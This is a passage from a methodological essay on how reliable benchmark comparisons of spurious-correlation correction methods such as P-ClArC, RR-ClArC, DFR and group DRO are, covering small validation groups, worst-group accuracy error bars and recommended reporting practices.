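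A base model's score can be misleading. On the tissue images with two minority groups, the ERM network made two errors on 200 validation images, both in the same minority group, so it seemed to have perfect accuracy on the other. Its AGA was 75.0% on the validation set but 55.3% on the test set, where its worst-group accuracy was 9.2%. If it classified nearly all majority images correctly, its test accuracy on the other minority group was only a little above 12%.

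#### Validation scores against test scores

Delzer and Bender plotted validation AGA against test AGA for many of their corrected models. Validation AGA was consistently too high, as expected after choosing the best of many. The order of the models also often differed between validation and test, which can affect the choice of model, whereas a constant excess would not.

For P-ClArC, the best model was plotted for each network layer at which the method could remove the cue. On Squares, validation and test AGA were both highest after the first layer, so selecting on validation AGA worked. On hair colour with one minority group, validation AGA was highest at layer 1 but test AGA was highest at layer 6, so selecting on validation AGA gave a worse model than the best one the search had found.

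Among the 20 RR-ClArC models with the highest validation AGA, validation and test AGA followed the same trend on Squares. On smiling, with group labels from SpRAy, test AGA varied widely among the 20, and validation AGA did not reflect the differences. The selected model did worse than P-ClArC and group DRO, although the model ranked twelfth by validation AGA would have done about as well as the best one with correct labels. On follicles with SpRAy's labels, selection was hardly better than picking a model at random.

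These errors can change the methods' ranking. P-ClArC came last on follicles, with an AGA of 76.6%. Another P-ClArC model that differed only in how it estimated the cue's direction had a test AGA of 81.1%, which would have ranked third of five. The 2026 scores therefore measure each method together with an unreliable selection step. Someone with so little data would face the same problem in practice, but a low score doesn't show that the method produced no good correction.

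Reliable selection requires many more validation images per group than the 2026 study had. If a group's true accuracy is 60%, estimating it with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 96 images. The smallest validation groups in Waterbirds and CelebA have 133 and 182 images, so tuning on those datasets is much more reliable.

### How precise are the test scores?

The test sets are larger, but WGA still depends on one group. In the 2026 study's hair colour test, the smallest group has 165 images. For an accuracy of 38%, the standard error is

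$$\sqrt{\frac{0.38\times 0.62}{165}}\approx 3.8\ \text{points},$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 31% to 45%. With two minority groups, the WGAs of the base model, DFR, group DRO and P-ClArC were 38.2%, 35.8%, 39.4% and 38.8%. These are all within one standard error of each other.

Delzer and Bender use DFR's result here as an example of AGA rising while WGA falls. The fall in WGA comes from four images, with 59 classified correctly instead of 63. Both models were tested on the same images, so only the images that one model got right and the other got wrong are evidence of a difference. Even if DFR lost four images and gained none, four fair coin flips would all land the same way 12.5% of the time. RR-ClArC and CFKD, with 92 and 86 correct, clearly improved on the base model, but it is uncertain which of the two is better.

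The test groups for follicles are probably even smaller. DFR had the highest WGA, 70.8%, and the other four methods all had 66.7%. These figures are consistent with 17 and 16 correct out of 24, so DFR may rank first because of one image.

Repeated runs don't remove this kind of error if every run uses the same test images. Joshi and colleagues report a WGA of 69.9% for group balancing on SpuCoAnimals, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points between runs. But each group has 500 test images, so the choice of images alone adds a standard error of about 2 points. Group balancing and PDE, at 69.9% and 70.1%, are effectively tied.

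### What should a comparison report?

A table of AGA and WGA leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge a ranking. Five additions would help:

- The number of training, validation and test examples in every group, along with the number of correct test answers. Two correct out of two sounds like 100%, but the 95% interval (by Wilson's method) runs from 34% to 100%.
- Results from several base models and several random divisions into training and validation data. Repeating only the correction would miss the variation that comes from the base model and from which two minority images end up in the validation set.
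- Intervals that include the uncertainty from the test images, and comparisons of methods image by image. Two methods with the same accuracy may get different images right.
- How many settings the researchers tried for each method, including ERM, and which labels they used to choose between them. A plot of test accuracy against the number of settings tried would show whether a method wins only after a long search.
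- Which groups each method used for training, which ones the researchers used for evaluation, and why they believe that these groups capture the cue.

The easiest of these additions for the 2026 study would be to publish the validation and test scores of every model in each search. Readers could then see how much of a method's deficit comes from the method itself and how much from choosing the wrong model.
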